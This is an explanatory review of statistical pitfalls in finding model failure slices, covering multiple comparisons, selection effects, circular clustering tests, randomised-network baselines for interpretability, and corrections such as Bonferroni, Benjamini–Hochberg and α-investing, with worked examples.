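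In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when this neuron is active does not mention the name. A program that proposes subsets from the input texts alone could therefore miss what such prompts have in common.

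These findings do not refute Bolukbasi and colleagues, partly because the studies use "neuron" for different things. BERT's 768 numbers are a running total that many parts of the network add to. Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap study the units that add to such a total. Each unit adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation. A unit can have one clear function even if each number in the total combines contributions from thousands of units.

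*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, studied units of this kind in another Qwen model. Most had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had several. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a piece of random text would activate it. Random text makes this test fairly easy, since even a roughly correct description can exclude most of it.

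They also found that neurons have most of their influence at their strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Averaging a neuron's activations can hide these. If a neuron outputs 0.1 for 97 questions and 5 for the other three, its mean is about 0.25, the same as if it had output 0.25 for all 100. Counting strong activations would distinguish the two cases and could give a program better descriptors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

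### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas where activity seemed related to the photographs, because the researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing.

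The team ran this network on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over the words in each sentence. They applied PCA to each layer and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had a p-value below 0.05. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and does not expect these weak correlations to remain significant after a correction.

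In the second part of the demonstration, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether a review is positive. The probe did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen, even though the network was random. A correction does not solve this problem, because the result need not be a fluke. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise words such as "awful". It would still be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

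The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomised copies that have the same architecture. The analyst applies the same method to all of them and calculates:

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper reports three tests, each with 100 copies:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Result |
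|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beats guessing, but none differs significantly from the random copies |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | Only the middle layers do significantly better than the copies |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The last layers do clearly better than the copies |

In the test with place names, the team randomised only the layers after the word embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through the random layers lowered this figure to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, so training had added something beyond the information in the embeddings.

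An analyst could use the same test for a list of phrases. Suppose "what is" has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to questions that ask for a description. If 30 of 99 randomised copies give a similarity at least as high, the p-value is 0.31, and the resemblance may come from shared words alone. If the program chose "what is" as the best of 200 phrases, it should also search all 200 phrases in every copy and use the best score from each. Otherwise, the test compares the trained network's best score out of 200 with a single score from each copy, which tends to make the p-value too low.

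A subset that fails this test can still be useful. A model may make more mistakes on questions that begin with "What is" even if a random network also groups those questions together. The test concerns what the network has learned, and its result depends on which parts the analyst randomises. For example, randomly rotating a layer's activations shows whether its individual neurons are special. The BERT study made this kind of comparison using random directions, and the neurons did not stand out.

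Some uncertainty remains even after such a comparison. The paper points out that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, and better estimates of the uncertainty do not by themselves show which is right. For example, if nearly every question that begins with "What is" is also short, the activations may not show which property matters. The analyst would need long questions that begin the same way to separate the two. The paper does not require this standard of evidence in exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which would include listing suggested phrases. The standard would apply once an analyst used the list to claim that the model had learned to treat those phrases alike.

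## How a search over many subsets produces false findings

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) defines a false discovery as a pattern in a sample that does not hold in the population the sample came from. A search over slices can produce false discoveries by chance even when the model performs equally well on every group. It can also exaggerate a real difference, or make the model seem to fail on a whole group by selecting only that group's failures. More data reduces chance findings and exaggeration, but a slice of only failures looks just as bad in a dataset a hundred times larger.

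### The probability of at least one false positive

Imagine that a model is equally accurate on *m* slices and that an analyst tests each one at the 5% level. Each test has a probability of 0.05 of giving a false positive and 0.95 of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the probability that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times. Therefore:

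P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^*m*

| Tests | Probability of at least one | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 50 |

Chung and colleagues use the figure for eight tests as a warning, because a search may test thousands of slices even on a modest dataset. The earlier table with 20 attributes has 147,350 slices, which would produce about 7,400 false positives.

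Slices overlap, so their tests are not independent. If the model's error rate happens to be high for married people, it is probably high for husbands too. In the extreme case, 100 tests might all cover the same people. The probability of at least one false positive would then be only 5%, but whenever one test was wrong, all 100 would be. The expected number of false positives would still be five. Overlap therefore tends to concentrate false findings in fewer searches.

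Much more than 5% of the findings can also be false when each test has a 5% error rate. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, give the example of 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real, and a test that detects 80% of real ones. The analyst can expect to find 8 real correlations and 4.5 false ones (5% of 90), so more than a third of the findings are false. If the same 10 real correlations were among 1,000 candidates, about 50 findings would be false, or 86% of the total.

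### The worst of 1,000 slices

A list sorted by error rate does not even need a significance test to mislead. Take a model that is wrong on 10% of examples of every kind, and a program that examines 1,000 separate slices of 50 examples each. A slice should contain five errors on average. The probability that it contains *k* or more comes from the binomial distribution:

P(*k* or more errors) = Σ C(50, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(50 − *j*), for *j* from *k* to 50

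Here C(50, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* examples are wrong. The probability of 12 or more errors is 0.0032, and the probability of 13 or more is 0.0010. Among 1,000 slices, about three will have at least 12 errors and about one will have at least 13. The model appears to fail about a quarter of the time on the slice at the top of the list, although it is no worse on that slice than on any other.

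With 500 examples in each slice, the same search looks much less alarming:

| | Slices of 50 | Slices of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the error rate | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Level that about three in 1,000 slices reach | 12 errors (24%) | 70 errors (14%) |
| Level that about one in 1,000 slices reaches | 13 errors (26%) | 72 errors (14.4%) |

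If the program ranked both sets together, small slices would almost certainly take the first hundred places. About 120 of them have an error rate of at least 16%, while the probability that even one large slice does is about 2%. Small slices would also take the last places, since about five of them contain no errors. A user who sorted the list the other way might conclude that the model was perfect on those groups.

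Significance tests remove some of the slices from this list, but not all. In a slice of 50, nine errors give a p-value of 0.058 and ten give 0.025, so a slice needs at least ten errors to pass at the 5% level. About 25 of the 1,000 slices have that many.

A large medical trial produced the same kind of pattern in real data. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*, randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to receive aspirin or a placebo, among other treatments. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes, a 23% reduction in the odds of death. The researchers also divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to increase the odds of death by 9% for people born under Gemini or Libra, and to reduce them by 28% for everyone else.

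The difference between those two groups of signs would have a p-value below 0.01 if tested on its own. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and nobody had a reason to choose Gemini and Libra before seeing the deaths. The group's best estimate for every sign was the overall result. The danger here was a false negative, because doctors who believed the subgroup result would have withheld a treatment that works.

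Nobody is likely to withhold aspirin from Geminis, but people with diabetes and people who had already had a heart attack also seemed not to benefit. These two differences were about as large as the one for star signs, and a doctor could easily have believed either of them. The ISIS-2 group found the result for people with a previous heart attack implausible because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in those same patients. Most proposed slices have sensible descriptions, such as "photographs taken at dusk", so an analyst cannot tell from the description that the pattern might be as spurious as the one for star signs.

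### Real differences that look too large

Even when a model does worse on a slice, most of the measured gap can be due to chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 15% on one slice of 50 examples and 10% on everything else, and the program lists only slices with at least 12 errors. This slice will be listed about 6% of the time. When it is, its measured error rate averages 26%, so a true gap of 5 percentage points looks like one of about 16. Any listing of this slice overstates its error rate, because 12 errors in 50 is already 24%.

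This exaggeration is called the selection effect, and it arises whenever the same data are used both to choose an extreme slice and to measure its error rate. It is much weaker in large slices. For slices of 500, a cut-off of 70 errors would let through about as many chance findings as before. A slice of that size with a true error rate of 15% would reach the cut-off three times in four, and its measured error rate in those cases would average just under 16%.

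The controlled audit in *Measurement Under Selection* gives a possible example. A language model had to find codes in documents containing linked tables, and the researchers compared error rates for questions with and without various properties. They selected properties using half of the 160 questions and checked them on the other half, confirming six. The three gaps that were largest in the first half shrank from 67, 55 and 44 percentage points to 48, 42 and 34 in the second, while the other three grew. This would be expected if chance had inflated the largest gaps most, but six overlapping properties and 80 questions per half are too few to prove it.

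Searching for patients whom a treatment harms can make the treatment look harmful when it has no effect. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) tested two such search methods on simulated drug trials. The hazard ratio compares the rate of bad outcomes with and without treatment. Its true value in the relevant subgroup was 1, meaning no effect, but the methods overstated it by 57% and 58%. The researchers had deliberately set loose thresholds to provoke false findings, so stricter settings would have declared fewer subgroups.

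*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that effects tend to be overestimated even after a correction for the number of tests, a problem known as the winner's curse. Such a correction, which sets a stricter threshold, can make it more likely that a listed slice really is worse than average, but the size of the gap still needs a separate estimate.

### Collecting only the failures

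Some slices look bad because the program has left out the examples that the model got right. Plumb and colleagues imagine an image classifier that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A clustering method could return only the 10% that the model misclassified. Since every photograph in this slice shows a zebra with a person, a user might conclude that the model has 0% accuracy on all such photographs.

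This mistake is not due to chance. With 200 such photographs, the slice would contain 20 errors out of 20. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the probability that 20 photographs in a slice chosen in advance are all errors is 10⁻²⁰, so the slice would pass a significance test even after a correction for billions of candidates. With 20,000 photographs, it would contain 2,000 errors out of 2,000. The individual errors are real, but the conclusion about zebras with people is false.

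A slice defined by the recorded attributes "zebra" and "person" does not have this problem, because it includes every photograph with both, whether or not the model got it right. The problem arises when a method uses the model's errors to help choose the examples in a slice, as Domino does when it gives them a high weight. Plumb and colleagues note that a random sample of misclassified images has a high error rate but may fit no single description, so an evaluation based only on error rates would count it as a success.

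Ranking patterns by the wrong measure can also fill a list with false ones, however much data there is. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a search of a dataset called Covtype for rules of the form "if A, then usually B". In the top 197 million rules, B was less likely when A was true than when it wasn't. The search required only that A and B often occur together and that B usually accompany A, which is easy to satisfy if B is common. Similarly, if a model is wrong 40% of the time, reporting every slice with an error rate above 30% could include slices where the model does better than average.

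### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Clustering data and then testing whether the clusters differ can also produce false findings. If we draw 100 random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and call the lower half cluster A and the upper half cluster B, their averages will be about −0.8 and 0.8. Welch's t-test gives a *t* of about 13, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of two different populations, although all the numbers came from one. The test is invalid here because it assumes that the groups were formed without using the numbers being compared.

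Statisticians call this double dipping, or circular analysis. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated it in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* using 2,000 simulated datasets of pure noise. They grouped the 100 points in each dataset into three clusters, then tested whether the averages of two randomly chosen clusters differed. The p-values were far too small, even though no real clusters existed.

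Splitting the data does not necessarily help. Gao and colleagues also formed clusters from one part of the data, used nearest neighbours to assign the points in the other part to those clusters, and ran the test only on the newly assigned points, but it still failed. In the example with 100 numbers, a cut at zero would separate new numbers into low and high ones just as it separated the old ones.

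Whether this affects a slice depends on what the analyst tests. If a program clusters photographs by an outside embedding and never uses the tested model's errors, an analyst can compare error rates between the clusters, though making many comparisons can still produce false findings. Comparing the embeddings would be circular, because the program used them to form the clusters. Comparing error rates is also circular if the program used errors or losses to form the clusters, even indirectly, as GEORGE can when it clusters a model's activations within each class.

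Training the embedding network on other data does not remove the circularity. In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) studied clusters formed from the internal representation of a network fixed in advance. Biologists might use such clusters to look for cell types and then test which genes differ between them. The measurements of those genes helped determine the clusters, so the ordinary p-values are still invalid. Both teams developed tests that account for the clustering step.

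### The same problem by hand, without a count

An analyst who browses charts is also searching through subsets, but usually doesn't record how many. Zhao and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher, Eve, who explores census data by linking charts of gender, salary, education and age. She runs one formal test, on the ages of unmarried people with doctorates. By then she has drawn conclusions from other charts and used them to decide where to look next. Two comparisons at the 5% level give a 9.8% risk of at least one false positive, and four give 18.5%.

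Researchers cannot always reconstruct the count afterwards. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" charts and "preliminary" tests for months until they no longer know which came first.

Even a complete record of the tests would omit those that would have been run if the data had been different. An analyst who tests only night photographs might have tested snowy scenes if the errors had appeared there. The same applies to a language model that reads the errors before proposing a description. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, apply this idea, from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, to visual exploration. They also recall the statistician John Tukey's warning that it is "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

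*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people are misled when they explore data. In the study, 28 students had up to 15 minutes to explore artificial data about shoppers or sleep and write down observations they considered reliable. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real. On average, over 60% of a student's observations were false. Among the observations that claimed a difference or relationship, 74% were false.

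These percentages depend on how few real relationships the data contained. The shopping data had 12 attributes, which make 66 possible pairs, and only six of those pairs were truly related. Someone picking pairs at random would have been wrong about 90% of the time. Real data may contain many more relationships, so an ordinary analyst might be wrong less often.

In their manual searches, the students also made many comparisons that they did not report. Zgraggen and colleagues replayed each session with the student and used eye-tracking data to identify these comparisons. They counted an average of 22 per session, against between five and six reported observations. They then tested the reported observations on the same data, correcting only for the number reported. On average, 11% of those that passed were false, about twice the 5% that the correction was meant to allow.

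Rewarding people for caution may not be enough to prevent false findings. In an experiment reported in *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024), participants earned more if they allowed for the number of comparisons, but they still controlled false discoveries less well than a standard statistical correction.

A high error rate in a slice is much stronger evidence of a real weakness if someone named the slice before seeing any results. If a developer suspects that the model struggles with night photographs, tests one slice of 50 and finds 13 errors, the p-value is 0.001. If a program finds 13 errors in the worst of 1,000 slices, the result is unremarkable, because at least one slice will have that many about 63% of the time even if the model is equally good on all of them. The evidence differs in this way even if the two slices contain exactly the same photographs. Its strength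 depends on how many other slices could have been reported instead once the errors were known, not on whether a person or a program proposed the slice. A program can at least record how many slices it tried.

### Sliders, reruns and changed thresholds

A program's recorded count may still be too low, because people adjust the program and run it again. If a Slice Finder user raises the minimum effect size and too few slices remain, the program searches further. If the user lowers it, the program rechecks the slices it has already examined and may list ones it had passed over. Either way, the user may see new candidates and can stop as soon as one looks interesting.

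Other changes amount to a new search of the same errors. An analyst might try different age ranges, another embedding, more clusters or a new random starting point. Even if each run is corrected to have only a 5% chance of reporting any false slices, ten independent runs would have a 40% chance of reporting at least one. Reruns on the same data are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5% unless every run gave the same result. Colleagues who search the same evaluation data further increase the chance of a false finding, especially if they mention only the searches that found something.

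Small adjustments to a single slice can also produce false findings. In the earlier example, a slice of 50 people with nine errors had a p-value of 0.058. If the analyst extends the slice's age range by a year and this adds one person, whom the model also got wrong, the p-value falls to 0.028. The new range may be just as reasonable. But if the analyst would have kept the old range if the model had been right about that person, the adjustment could only help the slice to pass.

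## Correcting for the number of subsets tested

A correction for multiple testing sets a stricter standard for each slice as the program tests more slices. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one false discovery across all the tests. Others limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false discoveries among all reported discoveries, where the share is zero if nothing is reported. If a team keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, it can expect at least 19 in 20 searches to report no false slices. Keeping the FDR at 5% instead means accepting about two false slices in a list of 40.

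If the model does equally well on every slice, every reported slice is a false discovery, and the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is usually lower, so a rule that limits only the FDR can report more slices.

### Four rules and ten slices

Suppose a program has tested *m* slices and sorted their p-values from smallest to largest. Among the rules that Hämäläinen and Webb set out for a limit of α are these four:

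- Bonferroni: report every slice with a p-value of at most α/*m*.
- Holm: compare the smallest p-value with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stop at the first that is too large.
- Benjamini–Hochberg: find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k* × α/*m*, and report the first *k* slices.
- Benjamini–Yekutieli: do the same, but divide each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.

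The first two limit the family-wise error rate and the last two limit the FDR. Here they are with α at 0.05 and ten slices, the last three of which have p-values of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.74:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
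| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| Slices reported | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg limits follow from a simple estimate. If all ten slices were harmless, an average of 0.25 of them would have a p-value of 0.025 or less. Five slices do, and 0.25 is 5% of five. The rule keeps every slice up to the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, so the third slice would stay on the list even if its p-value were 0.017, which is above its own limit.

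Correction makes real problems harder to detect. In the earlier example of 1,000 slices of 50 examples and an overall error rate of 10%, a slice needed ten errors to pass the test without correction, and it needs 16 with the Bonferroni correction. A slice with a true error rate of 30% reaches ten errors 96% of the time but 16 errors only 43% of the time. For the 147,350 slices of the 20-attribute table, the threshold would be 19 errors, which the same slice would reach 14% of the time.

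### What overlap does to the guarantees

The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees both hold however much the slices overlap. Bonferroni's holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But both rules can become far too strict when the overlap is large. If 100 slices all contained the same people, one test at 0.05 would be enough, but Bonferroni would test each slice at 0.0005.

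The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. The tests for married people and husbands are positively related, but those for men and women are not. If a program compares each slice with the rest of the data, a result that makes the model look worse on men makes it look better on women by the same amount. The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule allows for any relation between the tests, but with 147,350 slices it makes every p-value limit about 12 times stricter.

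Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that this extra strictness is unnecessary when each example is scored only as right or wrong and the analyst compares every group with an error rate fixed in advance. Benjamini–Hochberg then limits the FDR in large samples, however the groups overlap. The proof does not cover comparisons between a group and the rest of the same data, which slice tools usually make, but Cherian and Candès expect Benjamini–Hochberg to work there too. In their simulations with an income dataset, including two tasks that broke the assumptions, the FDR stayed well below the 10% limit they had set.

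Overlap causes another problem even when the guarantee holds. Suppose a list contains 20 overlapping slices that all reflect one real failure, plus one false slice. The share of false discoveries is 1 in 21, just under 5%. An analyst who merges the 20 duplicates is left with two findings, one of them false. Zhao and colleagues prove that people can select findings from a list without raising its FDR, but only if the tests are independent and the selection is unrelated to the p-values. Merging duplicates is a different kind of selection because it removes mostly real findings.

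### Testing slices as they arrive

Three of the four rules give final results only once every p-value is known, and Bonferroni requires the total number of tests. Someone still exploring the data has neither. Setting the threshold for the *j*-th test at α/2^*j* avoids this problem, but with α = 0.05 the tenth test then needs a p-value below about 0.00005.

Zhao and colleagues instead use α-investing, a method by Foster and Stine that treats the permitted error as money. The analyst starts with a small wealth and stakes part of it on each test by choosing a limit αⱼ. The wealth then changes as follows:

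- if the p-value is at most αⱼ, the wealth grows by a fixed return, usually α
- if not, it shrinks by αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)

The wealth may never fall below zero, so the highest limit an analyst can choose is wealth / (1 + wealth). The method controls the marginal FDR, a variant of the FDR. It is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the sum of the expected number of all discoveries and a constant. With α at 0.05, the constant is usually 0.95 and the starting wealth is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

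Here is a run of five tests in which the analyst risks half the wealth each time:

| Test | Wealth before | Limit | p-value | Result | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 0.012 | reported | 0.0975 |
| 2 | 0.0975 | 0.0465 | 0.21 | not reported | 0.0488 |
| 3 | 0.0488 | 0.0238 | 0.041 | not reported | 0.0244 |
| 4 | 0.0244 | 0.0120 | 0.004 | reported | 0.0744 |
| 5 | 0.0744 | 0.0359 | 0.024 | reported | 0.1244 |

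This suits an interactive tool because the analyst gets an answer after every test, can continue without saying how many more will follow, and never has to withdraw a finding because of later tests. The drawback is that the results depend on the order of the tests. If the same p-values had come in the order 0.21, 0.041, 0.012, 0.004 and 0.024, the two early failures would have reduced the wealth so much that none of the five slices would have been reported.

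Zhao and colleagues built the method into a tool, AWARE, which treats every filtered chart as a test of whether the filter makes a difference. Users can correct or delete these tests, and a gauge shows the remaining wealth. Under most of the staking rules they tried, the wealth can run out, and the user should then, in theory, stop exploring. One rule stakes less on small groups, where a test is less likely to succeed.

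Zhao and colleagues replayed 115 comparisons that people had made on census data. The two most cautious rules kept the average share of false discoveries below 5%, while others reached 9% on the largest samples. This evidence is imperfect because the team had to treat findings that passed the Bonferroni correction on the full dataset as the true ones, which favours cautious rules. The guarantee also requires that a harmless slice has at most probability αⱼ of passing, whatever the results of earlier tests. To ensure this, they assume the tests are independent, which rules out overlapping slices.

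### Slice Finder's filter

Slice Finder uses α-investing with an aggressive rule called best-foot-forward, which stakes all the available α-wealth on each test. If it stakes literally all of it, the first non-significant result leaves none for later slices. Chung and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that the search tests large slices first within each level, and large slices tend to be significant.

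They compared α-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg on the census data. α-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg detected more of the problematic slices than Bonferroni, and α-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two. But the paper does not explain how they knew which slices were truly problematic, and it describes Bonferroni's false discovery rate inconsistently. The comparison therefore only weakly supports choosing α-investing.

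A more serious weakness is that Slice Finder filters slices by effect size before testing them on the same data. If a table of 30,000 people contains 1,000 harmless slices of 25 people each, about 25 of those slices will reach an effect-size threshold of 0.4 by chance. As in the earlier calculation, each will have a *t* of about 2 or more, and so a p-value of about 0.03 or less. Nearly all of the 25 will therefore pass a test at the 5% level, whereas only about one in 20 harmless slices would pass without the filter.

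α-investing cannot repair this, because its guarantee depends on the probability of passing for the slices that actually reach the test. Here that probability is close to 1 for a harmless slice. Every false discovery also adds to the wealth, so the program can afford to continue.

The problem mostly affects small slices. In a slice of 100 people, an effect size of 0.4 means a *t* of about 4, which a harmless slice reaches at most about once in 10,000 tries. For large slices, the effect-size threshold therefore provides most of the protection against spurious findings, and the test adds little. A tool could avoid the problem by counting the slices it dropped as failed tests, or by combining the two steps. Cherian and Candès combine them by testing whether a group's error rate exceeds the average by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

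### Leaving slices out of the count

Filtering before testing can be legitimate, but Hämäläinen and Webb say that, for a harmless pattern, the quantity used to filter should be independent of the one used to test. Effect size fails this condition because it largely determines *t*.

Some slices can be left out of the number of tests being corrected for because they could never pass. Suppose a model makes four errors on 20 examples, and a slice contains ten of the examples. The most extreme result, with all four errors in the slice, has a probability of 0.043 by chance. That would pass a single test at 0.05, but with two tests Bonferroni's limit is 0.025, so the slice cannot pass wherever the errors fall. It can therefore never be a false discovery and doesn't need to be counted. The idea is often associated with the statistician Robert Tarone, and a procedure called LAMP applies it to searches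 over combinations of attributes.

Leaving out slices that are too small to reach significance can raise the p-value limit considerably for the rest. Take a dataset of 1,000 rows with 100 errors and 10,000 slices, of which 9,000 contain four rows or fewer. The lowest p-value any of those 9,000 could have is 0.00009, for a slice of four rows that are all errors. Counting only the other 1,000 slices gives a limit of 0.00005, which the small slices still cannot reach, so they can be left out. That limit is ten times higher than the 0.000005 required when all 10,000 are counted. Unlike Slice Finder's filter, this one uses only the sizes of the slices and the total number of errors, not where the errors fell.

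An analyst can also keep all the slices but set a looser limit for simple ones. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a method that divides the permitted error equally among the levels of the search, then equally among the slices on each level. In the 20-attribute table, each of the 100 one-condition slices gets a limit of 0.00017, about 490 times looser than under plain Bonferroni. The limit for each of the 142,500 three-condition slices becomes about three times stricter. The method therefore helps if most real failures have short descriptions, but not if they appear only when three conditions combine.

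In *Robust subgroup discovery*, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021) build a similar preference into the search. Their program adds a slice to its list only if the slice shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the slice's own description. They show that the gain from each addition is equivalent to a statistical test minus a penalty for the number of hypotheses.

### Shuffling the errors

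A program can measure the effect of overlap between slices without working out how they overlap. It shuffles the model's errors among the rows but leaves each row's attributes in place, so that any link between errors and attributes is due to chance. It then recalculates the test statistic for every slice and records only the highest value. After repeating this, say, 1,000 times, it calculates each slice's corrected p-value as the share of shuffles in which the highest value was at least as large as the slice's value in the original data.

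Nearly all the husbands stay in the married group in every shuffle, so when both groups look bad by chance, the highest value rises only once. With 100 identical slices, the method correctly makes no adjustment. With the 1,000 separate slices of 50 examples, at least one slice has 16 or more errors in about 2% of shuffles, and at least one has 15 or more in about 7%. The threshold is therefore 16 errors, the same as with Bonferroni, because the slices don't overlap.

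The program should compare slices by a p-value or a statistic such as *t*. If it used the raw error rate, tiny slices would have the highest rate in almost every shuffle, and large slices with real but moderate problems could never match that rate.

Shuffling simulates the case where no slice is worse than any other. To avoid falsely flagging harmless slices when others really are worse, the method needs a further condition, roughly that the harmless slices' results would vary in the same way in both cases. It also takes a lot of computing because every shuffle repeats the search. Hämäläinen and Webb note that complete permutation testing is often infeasible in pattern discovery, though faster approximate versions exist.

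### Bounds for every group at once

Cherian and Candès also calculate a bound on the size of the gap for every group, such that all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability. An analyst can then pick the most alarming group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

The method resamples the rows with replacement many times. Each time, it calculates how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, adjusts for the group's size and keeps the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin for all the groups. The number of groups can be infinite, as with all possible age ranges, provided the collection is not too complex.

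One example used 4,000 rows and a model that gives a range of values meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The input was a number between 0 and 5, and 1,275 intervals of it were checked. With 95% confidence, the ranges contain the right answer at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2.

Smaller groups get wider margins. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, a group a quarter the size of another has a margin twice as wide, but below a chosen share of the data (1% in their experiments), halving a group's size quadruples its margin. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In a simulation where the bounds should all have held at once in 90% of trials, they did so in 81% of trials with 200 rows and 88% with 1,600.

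### From search to corrected list

SubROC, the tool by Siegl and colleagues, searches for slices where a model's AUC is unusually low and tests up to 100 of them on a separate part of the data. For each slice, it draws 1,000 random sets of rows from that data, with the same size and the same mix of positive and negative cases. The p-value is the share of these sets with an AUC at least as low as the slice's. To correct for the number of slices tested, SubROC uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule, because the slices may overlap in any way.

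| Dataset | Rows | Slices proposed | Slices that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 100 | 99 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 100 | 77 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 100 | 22 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 100 | 38 |
| Approval | 690 | 41 | 0 |

These searches favoured large slices with a balanced mix of cases. When Siegl and colleagues ranked slices by AUC alone, the top five on each dataset averaged only 22 to 29 rows, and one of those 25 slices passed. The criteria used to rank slices can therefore matter as much as the correction applied afterwards.

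A flaw in SubROC's p-values is that they are exactly zero when none of the 1,000 random sets does as badly as the slice, and a p-value of zero passes any correction. Adding 1 to both counts, as in the earlier comparison with randomised networks, would make the lowest possible p-value about 0.001. But with 100 slices, the first Benjamini–Yekutieli limit is about 0.0001. A single bad slice could then never pass, because at least 11 slices would need the lowest p-value before any of them did. SubROC would need more than 10,000 random sets per slice for a single bad slice to pass.

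A decision tree can test and split at the same time. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that psychologists use to find exam questions that are unfair to some groups. To test for age, the program sorts people by age and adds up their prediction errors one by one, after subtracting the average error:

fluctuation = sum of (error − average error) so far / (standard deviation × √*n*)

If age makes no difference, the running sum of errors (prediction minus true value), taken in order of age, fluctuates around zero. Suppose a model's predictions are on average 0.1 too high for the younger half of 400 people and 0.1 too low for the older half, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum reaches about 20 at the midpoint, and dividing it by 0.5 × √400 gives 2, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 1.358. This threshold already accounts for testing every possible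 cut point, so the program doesn't need to divide ages into bins.

FairTree tests each attribute in this way with a Bonferroni correction, splits the data at the strongest change and repeats the process in both parts. In simulations with five attributes and no real differences, it wrongly reported a difference in 2% to 5% of datasets. With 500 people and a difference of 0.2 in average error between two groups, it detected a difference 94% of the time, compared with 9% for a version that used a permutation test.

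SliceLine never reported a slice in these simulations when the weight on error was 0.6. With a weight of 0.9 and no real differences, it reported at least one slice in 94% of datasets with 100 people, but only 3% of those with 1,000. SliceLine ranks slices without testing them, so it does not control this false-positive rate. The comparison of detection rates also favours FairTree, which uses the direction of the errors. SliceLine received squared errors, which a shift of 0.2 changes only slightly when the standard deviation is 0.5.

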